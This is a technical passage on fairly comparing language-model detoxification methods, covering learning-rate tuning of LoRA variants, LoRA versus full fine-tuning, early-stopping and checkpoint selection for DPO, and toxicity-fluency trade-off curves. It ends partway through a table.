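| Method | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | $6.3 \times 10^{-4}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{-3}$ | Best at any rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 9.12% | 17.54% | 20.46% | 19.83% | 20.46% |
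| DoRA | 9.19% | 17.66% | 20.82% | 19.87% | 20.82% |
| Init[AB] | 9.15% | 17.89% | 20.98% | 19.31% | 20.98% |
| MiLoRA | 11.25% | 19.56% | 19.60% | 17.93% | 20.03% |
| PiSSA | 13.67% | 20.68% | 19.11% | 15.53% | 20.68% |

At a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, PiSSA scores 13.67% and LoRA scores 9.12%, so a paper that used only that rate could report a 50% relative improvement over LoRA. At $6.3 \times 10^{-4}$, LoRA leads by 20.46% to 19.11%. When each method uses its best learning rate, PiSSA leads by 0.22 points.

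Running more seeds would not have exposed the problem, because the difference at $2 \times 10^{-5}$ is about 18 times its standard error and nearly any repetition would reproduce it. The difference between the two best scores is only a third of its standard error.

A shared learning rate can also favor different methods at different batch sizes. At $2 \times 10^{-4}$, plain LoRA beat PiSSA by 20.00% to 19.09% with a batch size of 16, but lost by about three points with a batch size of 64. Larger batches need higher learning rates, and $2 \times 10^{-4}$ is LoRA's best rate at a batch size of 16 but much too low at 64. Tuning only the batch size doesn't solve this. With the learning rate fixed at $2 \times 10^{-5}$, PiSSA reached at most 16.1% across the three batch sizes tested, compared with about 20.6% at each of them when Lee, Ko and colleagues tuned the learning rate.

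The other experiments gave similar results. On the small Qwen3-0.6B model, the best scores of all ten methods were within 0.84 points of one another. On the larger Llama-2 models, plain LoRA and four variants were within 1.81 points. Most of the differences between the eight preference losses similarly disappeared after tuning.

Small differences remained, and some depended on rank. On Gemma-3-1B, PiSSA was up to 1.67 points behind plain LoRA on mathematics at rank 32 and below, but 0.33 points ahead at rank 256. MiLoRA tended to do better at low ranks and worse at high ones. A comparison at a single rank can therefore slightly favor one variant even when every learning rate is well tuned.

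He, Ye and colleagues reached much the same conclusion with their own software, after more than 3,000 experiments with 20 LoRA variants on 22 language and image tasks. Learning rate mattered more than the other hyperparameters, and well-tuned plain LoRA matched or beat most of the variants. Lee, Ko and colleagues point out that this study used only one size of language model, with a fixed rank and training length. Their own study covers several model sizes, ranks and training lengths, but fewer variants.

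Neither study rules out a better variant. Lee, Ko and colleagues mention that LoRA-One reportedly led by about 2% on a Llama model after a thorough learning-rate search. They also kept the learning-rate schedule and the choice of layers fixed, and measured accuracy on the target tasks. A variant could match plain LoRA's accuracy while doing less damage to the model's other abilities, which would be valuable in detoxification.

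Most of this evidence comes from tasks other than detoxification. Solving mathematics problems requires a model to gain accuracy, while detoxification requires it to stop producing certain text and otherwise change as little as possible, so the variants might differ more on detoxification. The relation between $\alpha$, initialization and learning rate is more likely to carry over, because it follows from how LoRA and Adam work, not from the content of the training data.

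### Why the best learning rates differ

Lee, Ko and colleagues explain the different learning rates by the curvature of the loss. The simplest case is a model with a single weight $\theta$ and the loss $\frac{1}{2}\lambda\theta^2$, where $\lambda$ measures how sharply the loss curves. The gradient is $\lambda\theta$, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,\theta$$

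At $\eta = 1/\lambda$, training reaches the minimum in one step. Between $1/\lambda$ and $2/\lambda$, each step overshoots the minimum but ends closer to it, and above $2/\lambda$, each step ends further away. A real model has many weights, and its loss has a different curvature in each direction. The direction with the sharpest curvature limits the learning rate, so methods that start where the loss curves more sharply should need lower rates.

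To test this, Lee, Ko and colleagues estimated the largest curvature at the start of training for one type of attention matrix in Qwen3-0.6B.

| Method | Curvature relative to plain LoRA | Best learning rate relative to plain LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Init[AB] | about 2 times | 1.8 times lower |
| MiLoRA | about 2 times | 3.2 times lower |
| PiSSA | about 10 times | 10 times lower |
| OLoRA, LoRA-GA | up to 100 times | 18.2 times lower |

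The order is right, although the last row is far from proportional. The higher curvature probably comes from larger starting matrices. Moving $B$ by a small amount $D$ changes the layer by $DA$, so the same step has a larger effect when $A$ is large.

One result on Llama-2-7B does not fit the curvature argument well. PiSSA still worked at a learning rate of $1.1 \times 10^{-3}$, where the other methods fell to nearly zero on at least one task. If only curvature at the start mattered, PiSSA should have failed first. Curvature presumably changes during training, and the measurements cover only the start. They also can't explain differences between plain LoRA and variants such as DoRA that may begin at the same point. The simple rule is also for plain gradient descent, whereas Adam rescales its steps. The curvature argument is a good reason to expect different learning rates, but researchers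 still have to search for them.

This argument is another reason not to use the same learning rate for DPO and NPO, because their losses have different curvature even with identical LoRA settings.

### Comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning

Some comparisons train one method with LoRA and another by updating all the weights, so the result depends on both the loss and whether LoRA was used. REPO's results on different models have a related problem, since only the Gemma-2B runs used LoRA.

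Thinking Machines Lab compared LoRA and full fine-tuning after tuning the learning rate for every condition. The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times that for full fine-tuning, in both supervised and reinforcement learning. At those rates, the two methods did equally well on small and medium-sized datasets. LoRA learned less efficiently when the dataset was too large for its rank, and in some settings large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning.

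Detoxification datasets are small by this standard, and the batches usually are too. If a LoRA run at rank 64 barely reduces toxicity, a poor learning rate is a more likely cause than too few trainable parameters. But in its supervised learning experiments, Thinking Machines Lab measured how well models predicted held-out text, not the text they generated, so equal performance there does not guarantee equal toxicity.

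Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (October 2026) give the clearest demonstration of the effect of tuning in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*. They trained models with 400 million parameters to judge whether a user's prompt is safe. This task is closer to detoxification than mathematics is, but the model learns to label harmful text instead of learning not to write it. LoRA, with rank and scaling factor both set to 16, trained about a fiftieth as many parameters as full fine-tuning. Both methods used the same 29,095 examples, with 15 seeds each.

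Before the runs, Alderete and colleagues decided to count LoRA and full fine-tuning as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lay entirely within 2 points of zero. They first compared the two at learning rates from earlier work, $2 \times 10^{-4}$ for LoRA and $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for full fine-tuning. They then tried six rates for each method on a validation set, with five seeds per rate, and repeated the comparison at each method's best rate. The accuracies give equal weight to safe and unsafe prompts.

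| Learning rates | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Lead of full fine-tuning | 90% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From earlier work | 82.57% | 84.63% | 2.06 points | 1.17 to 2.95 | inconclusive |
| Chosen on validation data | 84.45% | 84.07% | −0.37 points | −0.75 to 0.00 | equivalent |

In the first comparison, full fine-tuning was ahead, but the interval was too wide to show whether its lead was more or less than 2 points. This lead disappeared after the learning-rate search. The best rate for each method was a quarter of its original one, so the tenfold ratio between them held. But on the validation set, LoRA lost 3.4 points with its original rate, while full fine-tuning lost only 0.2. Using the same ratio as earlier work was therefore not enough for a fair comparison. The unusually large scaling factor may have made LoRA more sensitive to a high learning rate.

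Part of the change came from full fine-tuning, which scored 0.56 points lower on the test set at its new rate, while LoRA gained 1.88 points. This does not undermine the conclusion, because LoRA's tuned score is within 0.2 points of full fine-tuning's original score.

In an earlier search, Alderete and colleagues had chosen LoRA's learning rate on the test set, and the score rose by 1.04 to 1.34 points. They calculated that picking the best of several noisy test scores could produce a gain of 1.03 points without any real improvement, so they then chose the learning rate on separate validation data.

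These results cover only encoders, which read the whole prompt at once and do not generate text. Alderete and colleagues also tested a matching text-generating model, but did not search the learning rates for both methods. Full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 2.75 points when the model gave only a label through an added output layer. When the model was trained to write a one-sentence reason after the label, the two methods were about equal, with LoRA at 82.69% and full fine-tuning at 82.60%. Detoxification also trains on whole passages of text, so the result with written reasons may be more relevant to it. But LoRA's learning rate was probably too high in these runs. Halving it raised accuracy by 1.67 points when the model generated only a one-word verdict, so some of the apparent benefit of writing reasons may come from comparing against an untuned baseline.

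LoRA and full fine-tuning may differ in other ways even when they reach the same toxicity. Alderete and colleagues cite work in which the two had similar accuracy but changed the weights along different directions. If a paper trains its new method with LoRA and its baseline without it, better fluency might come from LoRA rather than the new method. A comparison of the losses alone should therefore use LoRA for both methods or for neither. A comparison of complete systems can use whichever kind of training suits each method, as long as both get the same tuning budget. According to Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the Thinking Machines Lab experiments, LoRA uses about 67% as much compute as full fine-tuning, so a budget measured in compute would allow about one and a half times as many LoRA runs.

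### Searching over rank alone

Some researchers tune the wrong setting in their LoRA baseline. In *From Parameters to Data*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced P2D, which trains only the 10% of attention heads that seem most relevant to a task, on a selected 10% of the data. To show that their LoRA baseline was fair, they tried four ranks on Qwen-2.5-7B. On grade-school mathematics problems, LoRA's accuracy was 71.83% at rank 32, 73.52% at 64, 75.18% at 128 and 75.42% at 256. P2D scored 78.82%, and they concluded that the remaining gap was "structural rather than capacity-bounded".

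The search is good evidence that a rank above 128 would not have helped much at those settings, but it doesn't show that LoRA had reached its best performance. The paper gives a single learning rate, $2 \times 10^{-5}$, for both methods. P2D trains the original weights of the chosen heads directly, so a rate typical of full fine-tuning probably suits it. LoRA usually needs a rate about ten times higher. In the Gemma-3-1B experiments, $2 \times 10^{-5}$ gave plain LoRA less than half its best accuracy. Chen and colleagues also used LoRA only on three types of attention matrix, the placement that did badly in Thinking Machines Lab's experiments. A low learning rate and a poor choice of layers could explain the gap just as well as a structural limit of LoRA could.

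The numbers in the rank search also don't match those in the main results. The 78.82% for P2D is the average over three models, while its score on Qwen-2.5-7B alone is 82.56%. LoRA at rank 128 scores 79.45% on that model in the main results, with the same selected data as P2D, but 75.18% in the rank search. The main results support a gap of about 3 points at the published settings. A LoRA run with a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-4}$ that also adapts the feed-forward matrices would be a much better test of whether that gap is structural.

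The same low learning rate may have affected a separate finding. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on general conversations, its accuracy on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, fell from 74.23% to 56.34% with full fine-tuning, but only to 63.12% with LoRA and 67.45% with P2D. LoRA may protect knowledge better, or it may simply have changed the model less. The same ambiguity arises in detoxification papers when a LoRA baseline stays fluent but remains fairly toxic.

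### LoRA in detoxification experiments

Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking mBad!*, used LoRA for detoxification. They fine-tuned four multilingual models on 300 neutral sentences in one language, then measured toxicity in several others. They trained for 20 epochs and searched over learning rates of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and $2 \times 10^{-4}$, ranks of 16 and 32, $\alpha$ values of 32 and 64, and batch sizes of 4, 6 and 8.

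These settings make 24 combinations but only four values of $\alpha$ times the learning rate. The size of the first updates depends on that product, so the combinations are less varied than they seem.

| $\alpha$ | Learning rate | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.00064 |
| 64 | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.00128 |
| 32 | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.0064 |
| 64 | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.0128 |

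The values have a fivefold gap in the middle, and the best setting could lie in that gap or above the highest value. The three batch sizes are too close together to add much. With the same 24 runs, Beniwal and colleagues could have fixed the rank, $\alpha$ and batch size and tried eight learning rates with three seeds each.

Beniwal and colleagues do not report which combination they chose, or whether they used the same one for all languages and models. The results varied widely. One model became 10.4 points less toxic on average after training on Spanish, but 9.6 points more toxic after training on Hindi. They attribute such differences to the languages' scripts and shares of the original training data. This may be right, but 20 passes over 300 sentences at a high learning rate could also damage a model more in some languages than in others. They did not test DPO or direct weight edits,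 so their results cannot be used to compare LoRA-trained detoxification with those methods.

### Comparing LoRA with a direct weight edit

The ProFS paper compares DPO with a direct edit, using LoRA for DPO on the larger models. ProFS involves no gradient training, but its edit is also a low-rank change. Removing the directions $v_1, \ldots, v_k$ from a matrix $W$ adds $-\sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i v_i^\top W$ to it. This change has rank at most $k$, which was 10 for the larger models. LoRA at rank 64 could therefore reproduce the edit exactly if it were applied to the same feed-forward matrices. Ten columns of $B$ would hold the directions $v_i$, the corresponding rows of $A$ would hold $-4v_i^\top W$ to cancel LoRA's scaling factor of 0.25, and the remaining columns and rows would be zero.

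So if ProFS removes more toxicity than DPO with LoRA, the rank is not the reason. Either DPO's loss or data favored a different weight change, or its settings prevented training from reaching one as good as the ProFS edit.

The learning rate may again be the problem. ProFS's DPO baseline took its default settings from the earlier DPO experiments on GPT-2, which updated all the weights at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. If the LoRA runs kept that rate, it was probably far too low, because LoRA usually needs about ten times the rate of full fine-tuning. The baseline's $\alpha$ was also 16, half the value that Thinking Machines Lab used, and a lower $\alpha$ requires an even higher rate.

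A fairer test would train DPO with LoRA on the matrices that ProFS edits, using a rank of at least 10 and trying learning rates from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-3}$. It would tune ProFS's number of directions and first edited layer equally carefully, on the same validation pairs. If ProFS still reduced toxicity more than DPO at similar fluency, the advantage would come from the method rather than from a badly tuned baseline.

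## When should each method stop training?

Two runs with well-chosen learning rates can still give a misleading comparison if one stopped too early and the other ran too long. Many papers describe the stopping rule only by a number of epochs or a patience value, and a patience value alone is not enough to repeat the run.

### How early stopping works

During training, the software regularly scores the model on validation examples. Hugging Face's *Callbacks*, a documentation page for a widely used training library, describes the usual procedure. The user chooses which score to monitor and whether to check it after a set number of updates or once per epoch. Training ends when the score fails to improve by more than a set threshold for a set number of checks in a row, called the patience.

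Suppose the validation loss at seven successive checks is 0.520, 0.430, 0.400, 0.405, 0.398, 0.402 and 0.404. With a patience of 2 and no threshold, training stops at the seventh check, and the fifth check has the best model. With a patience of 1, training stops at the fourth check. With a patience of 2 and a threshold of 0.005, the drop from 0.400 to 0.398 is too small to count, so training stops at the fifth check.

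Patience is a number of checks, so how many updates it allows depends on the interval between checks. A patience of 10 allows 200 updates without progress if the checks are 20 updates apart, and 5,000 if they are 500 apart. The larger figure is about three times the length of Lee and colleagues' DPO run on GPT-2 medium.

The choice of which checkpoint (saved copy of the weights) to keep also matters. When a run with a patience of 10 ends, the model has trained for ten checks beyond its best score. By default, Keras' *EarlyStopping* doesn't restore the best weights, so the user gets the final ones. In detoxification, those extra updates could lower toxicity further and also damage fluency.

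### Why one rule treats methods differently

For a single pair, the DPO loss is

$$\ell = \log\left(1 + e^{-\beta m}\right)$$

where $m$ is, as before, the change in the gap between the two log-probabilities. At the start $m$ is zero, so the loss is $\ln 2$, or 0.693, for every pair and every $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, it falls to 0.313 at $m = 10$ and 0.127 at $m = 20$. It never reaches zero, so there is always something to gain from a larger gap.

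The validation loss can keep falling after toxicity has levelled off. If a toxic continuation starts with a log-probability of −100, the model is already extremely unlikely to produce it word for word. Lowering the log-probability to −120 reduces the loss but may not visibly change the generated text.

The stopping point also depends on $\beta$. Between $m = 10$ and $m = 20$, the loss falls by 0.186 with $\beta = 0.1$ but only by 0.007 with $\beta = 0.5$. A threshold of 0.01 could end the run with $\beta = 0.5$ while the run with $\beta = 0.1$ continued, even if both models were changing at the same rate.

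Fine-tuning on clean text uses a next-token loss, which has a floor above zero because no model can predict text perfectly. On a small dataset, the validation loss typically falls to a minimum and then rises as the model memorizes its training examples. The model predicts new clean text best at that minimum, but how well it predicts depends largely on topic and style. Toxicity may have leveled off long before then or may still be falling.

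An adversarial method such as REPO has no single loss that should keep falling, because its discriminator and its language model train against each other. If the language model succeeds, the discriminator can only guess, and its loss is $\ln 2$ when there are equal numbers of both kinds of example. But a badly trained discriminator would also have a loss of about $\ln 2$, so researchers can't use this value alone to decide when to stop. This may be one reason why the REPO paper trains every method for a fixed number of epochs.

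Direct edits and activation steering have no training run to stop, so the choice of strength takes the place of a stopping rule. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) steered GPT-2 medium by subtracting a toxicity vector from its last layer. Raising the strength from 30 to 40 lowered toxicity from 0.310 to 0.250 but raised perplexity from about 24 to about 28. Lee and colleagues chose a steering strength that gave roughly the same perplexity as their DPO model, so the point at which DPO stopped also determined how strongly they steered. A longer DPO run would probably have raised perplexity and allowed stronger steering.

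### One DPO baseline in different papers

The same baseline can look strong or weak depending on how long it is trained. Three papers report results for GPT-2 medium trained with DPO on preference pairs from the same dataset, with early stopping, and tested on the same challenge prompts.

| Paper | Pairs available | Patience | Classifier | Toxicity | Relative drop | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
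| Lee and colleagues | 24,576 | 10 | Perspective | 0.453 → 0.208 | 54% | 21.7 → 23.3 |
| Uppaal and colleagues | 2,000 | 10 | Detoxify | 48.00% → 36.36% | 24% | 29.7 → 29.9 |
| Yang and colleagues | 24,576 | 30 | Detoxify | 0.545 → 0.210 | 61% | 21.8 → 23.3 |

In a later conference version of their paper, Lee and colleagues say their run converged after about 6,700 pairs instead of 6,000, with the same toxicity and perplexity. At four pairs per update, that is about 1,700 updates instead of 1,500. Neither version gives the interval between checks.

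Uppaal and colleagues reused the code and settings, but their dataset was much smaller, so training could easily have stopped at a different point. One pass over 2,000 pairs takes 500 updates, so matching the original run would take at least three passes. They don't report how many updates the model received.

The different classifier probably doesn't explain why the drop was only 24%, because Yang and colleagues also used Detoxify and found a 61% relative drop with DPO on this model. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, though. The unchanged model scores 0.545 in one paper and 48.00% in the other, so some detail of generation or scoring must differ.

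Yang and colleagues may have scored Lee and colleagues' original DPO model instead of training a new one. The two papers report identical perplexity and word-overlap scores for GPT-2 medium, to the last printed digit, both before and after DPO. That would be surprising if Yang and colleagues had trained a new model with the settings in their appendix, which include ten times Lee and colleagues' learning rate and four times as many pairs per update. Lee and colleagues had released their trained models, and Andrew Lee co-wrote both papers. If it is the same model, the two classifiers agree reasonably well on how much DPO helped.

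Perplexity also rose by only 0.5% in Uppaal and colleagues' DPO model, compared with 7.6% in the original run, which suggests that their model changed less. The papers must calculate perplexity differently, since the unchanged model's score is 29.7 in one and 21.7 in the other, but that is unlikely to explain a fifteenfold difference in the relative increase.

So toxicity probably fell less because the model moved less from its starting point. Training may have stopped too soon, or 2,000 pairs may be too few for a larger improvement, and the contrast doesn't show which. To find out, researchers could train on the 2,000 pairs for 1,700 updates, save regular checkpoints and measure the toxicity of each. If toxicity fell to about the level in the original run, the published baseline had stopped too early.

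Yang and colleagues may instead have trained their larger models for too long. They allowed up to five epochs with a patience of 30 and added a KL penalty, choosing its weight to maintain each model's perplexity and word-overlap score. On Llama-3.1-8B, word overlap hardly changed, but perplexity rose from about 7 to 15. Perplexity also rose by 72% on Gemma-2-2B and by 28% on Mistral 7B. An earlier checkpoint might have had similar toxicity with a smaller rise in perplexity, but the paper doesn't report when the runs stopped.

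This affects the paper's claim for its own method, which makes small adjustments to many of the model's internal activations. On Llama, one setting of the method matched DPO's toxicity of 0.241 with a much lower perplexity of about 7. Part of this perplexity advantage may be due to training DPO for too long. DPO had higher word overlap, at 0.221 compared with 0.196, so even at these stopping points the edited model is not better on every measure.

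### Overoptimization

Training for longer can make a model worse even while the training objective improves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this for models trained against a learned reward. It used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained a second reward model on the gold model's labels. Pushing the second model's score too high could lower the gold score, an effect called overoptimization.

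DPO can overoptimize even though it has no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 judged how often each model's summaries beat those in the dataset. As KL divergence from the original model grew, this win rate generally rose and then fell. The smallest model reached its peak almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO.

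The decline often began well before the end of the first epoch. Runs with a low $\beta$, which lets the model move further from its starting point, did best after about a quarter of the data. Researchers who train every method for one epoch could therefore test some of them long after their best point.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues fitted the win rate with a formula from the earlier work on reward models:

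$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL divergence}}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Setting the derivative to zero shows that quality peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and falls as the model moves further from the original. The formula had about half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fit about as well as the formula. The data are therefore stronger evidence that quality rises and then falls than that it follows this particular equation.

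Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues also found no strong relationship between DPO loss and win rate across checkpoints, so the loss was a poor guide to the peak. They also measured how often each trained model gave the preferred text the higher score. This accuracy had little or no correlation with win rate for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. Stopping on validation loss therefore has a serious weakness, although Lee and colleagues' run shows that it can still produce a useful detoxified model.

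More recent work tracks the distance from the original model during training. In *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) introduced ε-DPO, a version of DPO that adjusts $\beta$ separately for each pair, with ε controlling the size of the adjustments. They saved a checkpoint every 0.2 epochs and found that a larger ε made both KL divergence and the win rate rise faster, but larger values tended to do worse at the beginning of training. The best value of ε can therefore depend on when the run stops.

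Lee, Han and colleagues also compared ε-DPO with TR-DPO, which periodically replaces or updates the frozen reference model. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, using four values of $\beta$ for each method. TR-DPO moved the model further from the original and had a lower win rate than ε-DPO at the same KL divergence. Comparing only the finished models would not have shown how much of any improvement came from moving further.

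These experiments measured summaries and chatbot answers, so the curve may look different for detoxification. Toxicity might keep falling or level off while the text becomes repetitive or less relevant. The same caution applies because a preference loss compares only the texts in the dataset and is a poor measure of the quality of other texts the model could write.

### Four stopping rules

Researchers could stop every method after the same number of epochs, or decide when to stop using each method's own validation loss, a shared validation measure of toxicity and fluency, or a limit on KL divergence. The choice of stopping rule can change which method performs best. The table gives invented results for DPO and clean-text fine-tuning, both starting from a model with a toxicity of 0.45 and a perplexity of 21.7.

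| Method | Updates | Own validation loss | Toxicity | Perplexity | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1,000 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 22.5 | 0.02 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 23.4 | 0.05 |
| DPO | 3,000 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 25.6 | 0.11 |
| DPO | 4,000 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 29.0 | 0.20 |
| Clean text | 1,000 | 2.90 | 0.33 | 21.9 | 0.01 |
| Clean text | 2,000 | 2.84 | 0.27 | 22.2 | 0.02 |
| Clean text | 3,000 | 2.83 | 0.23 | 22.6 | 0.04 |
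| Clean text | 4,000 | 2.85 | 0.19 | 23.1 | 0.06 |

If both methods stop after 2,000 updates, the DPO model is much less toxic than the clean-text model. After 4,000, the clean-text model is slightly less toxic and far more fluent. A fixed training length takes little compute, is easy to check, and suits an experiment that changes only one component of a method. But in a comparison of well-tuned methods, it favors whichever method is near its best at the chosen length. Training for equal epochs also gives the methods different numbers of updates if they use different amounts of data.

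When each method stops at its own lowest validation loss, DPO runs for 4,000 updates and clean-text training for 3,000. DPO then has lower toxicity but much worse perplexity. This rule lets methods learn at different speeds and requires no generated text. But the two losses measure different things, and neither directly measures what the researchers want to compare. The rule also doesn't apply to edits or steering.

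Researchers might apply one rule to every method and choose the checkpoint with the lowest toxicity among those whose perplexity is at most 10% above the original model's. Here the perplexity limit is 23.9, so they would choose DPO after 2,000 updates and clean-text training after 4,000. The clean-text model has the lower toxicity, at 0.19 versus 0.21, but it is still improving at its last checkpoint, so the researchers should extend that run before they draw a conclusion. They can use the same rule to choose the strength of an edit or a steering vector.

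The disadvantage is that each check requires generating up to 150,000 tokens, assuming 300 validation prompts and 25 continuations of 20 tokens per prompt. The scores are also noisy. If the average toxicity per prompt has a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error over 300 prompts is 0.017, so a change of 0.01 between two checks could easily be chance. Using the same prompts every time removes part of this noise. Saving checkpoints throughout a long run and choosing among them afterward is also safer than ending training at the first bad score.

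With a KL limit of 0.02, DPO wins by 0.26 to 0.27. A KL limit shows which method removes more toxicity for a given amount of change, so a method can't win only by changing the model more. But because KL divergence doesn't distinguish useful changes from harmful ones, a method that needs a larger change to work well may lose under a tight limit, even if that change does no harm.

KL divergence is better measured on ordinary text than on prompts that used to produce insults. A detoxified model should differ from the original on those prompts, so a limit measured there would penalize the intended change. Researchers also need to state the direction of the measure, because the divergence of the new model from the original generally differs from the reverse. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues used the first direction for their main curves, while Lee, Han and colleagues used the second to track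 training.

The shared measure of toxicity and fluency is the best of the four for choosing between finished methods, because it applies to every method and captures what users care about. Researchers should set the rule before training and allow each method the same number of checkpoints or strength settings. Reporting KL divergence as well would show whether the winning method had simply changed the model more.

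### Choosing a checkpoint on the test prompts

None of these rules works as intended if researchers choose the checkpoint using the same prompts they use for the final result. The reported toxicity will then tend to be lower than the model's toxicity on prompts not used for training or selection, because the winner's curse applies to checkpoints as it does to configurations.

Letting every method report its lowest-scoring checkpoint doesn't make the comparison completely fair, because methods with noisier scores benefit more. Suppose two methods have the same true toxicity at all of 20 checkpoints, but the random error in the scores has a standard deviation of 0.01 for one and 0.02 for the other. If the errors are independent and normal, the lowest score will on average be about 0.019 too low for the first method and 0.037 too low for the second, so the noisier method will appear better by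 about 0.018. The real effect is probably smaller because errors at neighboring checkpoints are usually correlated, but some published margins are no larger than 0.018.

Choosing an editing strength this way causes the same problem. Yang and colleagues use results on the challenge prompts to highlight the settings of their activation-editing method that compete best with DPO, and they describe no separate prompts for making this choice. They report that editing 55% of the neurons gives the best balance between toxicity and word overlap. On GPT-2 medium, this setting has a toxicity of 0.203, compared with 0.210 for DPO, a difference small enough that modest selection bias could explain it. Editing 80% of the neurons lowers toxicity to 0.123, so the method can clearly remove more toxicity than that DPO run did. It is much less certain that the text is equally good, since word overlap falls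 from 0.193 in the unchanged model to 0.179.

Separate validation prompts are easy to get because RealToxicityPrompts has about 25,000 prompts in its most toxic band, far more than the challenge subset contains. Researchers can use a few hundred prompts from that band, excluding those in the challenge subset, to choose every checkpoint and strength setting, then run the selected models once on the challenge prompts.

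## How can methods be compared when each gives up some fluency?

Almost every detoxification method can remove more toxicity if researchers let it damage the model more. Lengthening a steering vector, editing more layers or raising the learning rate usually lowers toxicity but makes the text worse. A table with one toxicity score per method therefore reflects both how good the methods are and how much damage the researchers accepted.

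### Operating points and curves

A method run at one strength gives one pair of toxicity and fluency, its operating point. Running it at many strengths traces a curve. To compare two curves, let $T_M(c)$ be the lowest toxicity that method $M$ reaches without its perplexity going above $c$:

$$T_M(c) = \min_{s\,:\,\mathrm{PPL}_M(s)\,\le\, c} \mathrm{Tox}_M(s)$$

Here $s$ is the strength. Method A dominates method B if $T_A(c)$ is never higher than $T_B(c)$ and is lower for some values of $c$. A user who cares only about these two measures then has no reason to choose B. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how much perplexity the user will accept.

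The table gives invented toxicity scores for three methods, starting from a model with a toxicity of 0.45 and a perplexity of 22.

| Method | Perplexity 22.5 | Perplexity 23 | Perplexity 25 | Perplexity 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| B | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

A comparison of A and B at a perplexity of 23 would correctly favor A, and one at 28 would correctly favor B. C is more toxic than both at every perplexity, but it would appear less toxic than A if a paper ran C at 28 and A at 22.5. The paper's table would then list a toxicity of 0.27 for C and 0.30 for A.

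### ProFS, DPO and DExperts

With 500 pairs each on GPT-2 medium, ProFS left much less toxicity than DPO but raised perplexity more, so neither method was better on both measures. Uppaal and colleagues also tried ProFS on a lower set of layers, which gives it a second pair of toxicity and perplexity results.

| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 48.00% | 29.70 | – |
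| DPO | 37.61% | 29.78 | 0.3% |
| ProFS, layers 10 to 20 | 32.04% | 30.37 | 2.3% |
| ProFS, layers 15 to 24 | 26.83% | 32.50 | 9.4% |

None of the three detoxified models is better than another on both toxicity and perplexity. DPO lost almost no fluency, as its perplexity rose by only 0.08, well within the standard deviation of 0.21 between runs. We don't know how toxic DPO would be at a perplexity of 30.37 or 32.50, so we can't tell from the table which method is better at equal perplexity. The lower-layer edit comes closest to such a comparison, since its perplexity is only 0.59 higher than DPO's and its toxicity is 5.6 points lower.

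Dividing each method's drop in toxicity by its rise in perplexity would not settle which is better. DPO's rise in perplexity is so small that it could just as well be zero, which makes its ratio unreliable, even at 130 points per unit of perplexity compared with 24 and 8 for the two edits. The ratio also favors whichever method ran at the gentlest setting, because the first reductions in toxicity usually raise perplexity the least.

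The original DPO run by Lee and colleagues cut toxicity by 54% and raised perplexity by 7.6%, while the stronger ProFS edit cut toxicity by 44% and raised perplexity by 9.4%. This is weak evidence, because the two papers measured toxicity and perplexity differently and this DPO run used far more pairs. But it gives some reason to doubt that ProFS would still be ahead if DPO had plenty of data and could give up as much fluency.

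Uppaal and colleagues also compared ProFS with other detoxification methods, including DExperts. For this table, they used GPT-2 XL to measure the perplexity of the text each method generated.

| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity of generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 48.00% | 18.51 |
| DPO | 36.26% | 18.97 |
| Toxification Reversal | 27.94% | 18.73 |
| ProFS | 26.83% | 19.03 |
| DExperts | 13.87% | 26.43 |

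DExperts is much less fluent than ProFS, even though its perplexity in the tables is lower (26.43 against 32.50). The two tables report different kinds of perplexity. Perplexity on WikiText-2 measures how well the detoxified model predicts text that people wrote, while the perplexity of generated text measures how predictable that model's own output is to another model.

ProFS looks better by the second measure. Its toxicity is 9.4 points lower than DPO's and its perplexity is only 0.06 higher, so this compares the two at nearly equal fluency. Toxification Reversal has lower toxicity and lower perplexity than DPO, though it needs two passes through the model for every token. DExperts has by far the lowest toxicity but also by far the worst fluency. A few runs at lower settings of its strength parameter would show whether it can match ProFS's 26.83% toxicity at a perplexity near 19.

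### Matching the cost

The simplest remedy is to adjust each method until it costs the same and then compare toxicity. Lee and colleagues did this for three steering vectors, scaling each one until perplexity was close to that of their DPO model. (The caption of their table says they matched the unchanged model, but its perplexity was 21.7, and the numbers fit DPO.)

| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity |
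|---|---|---|
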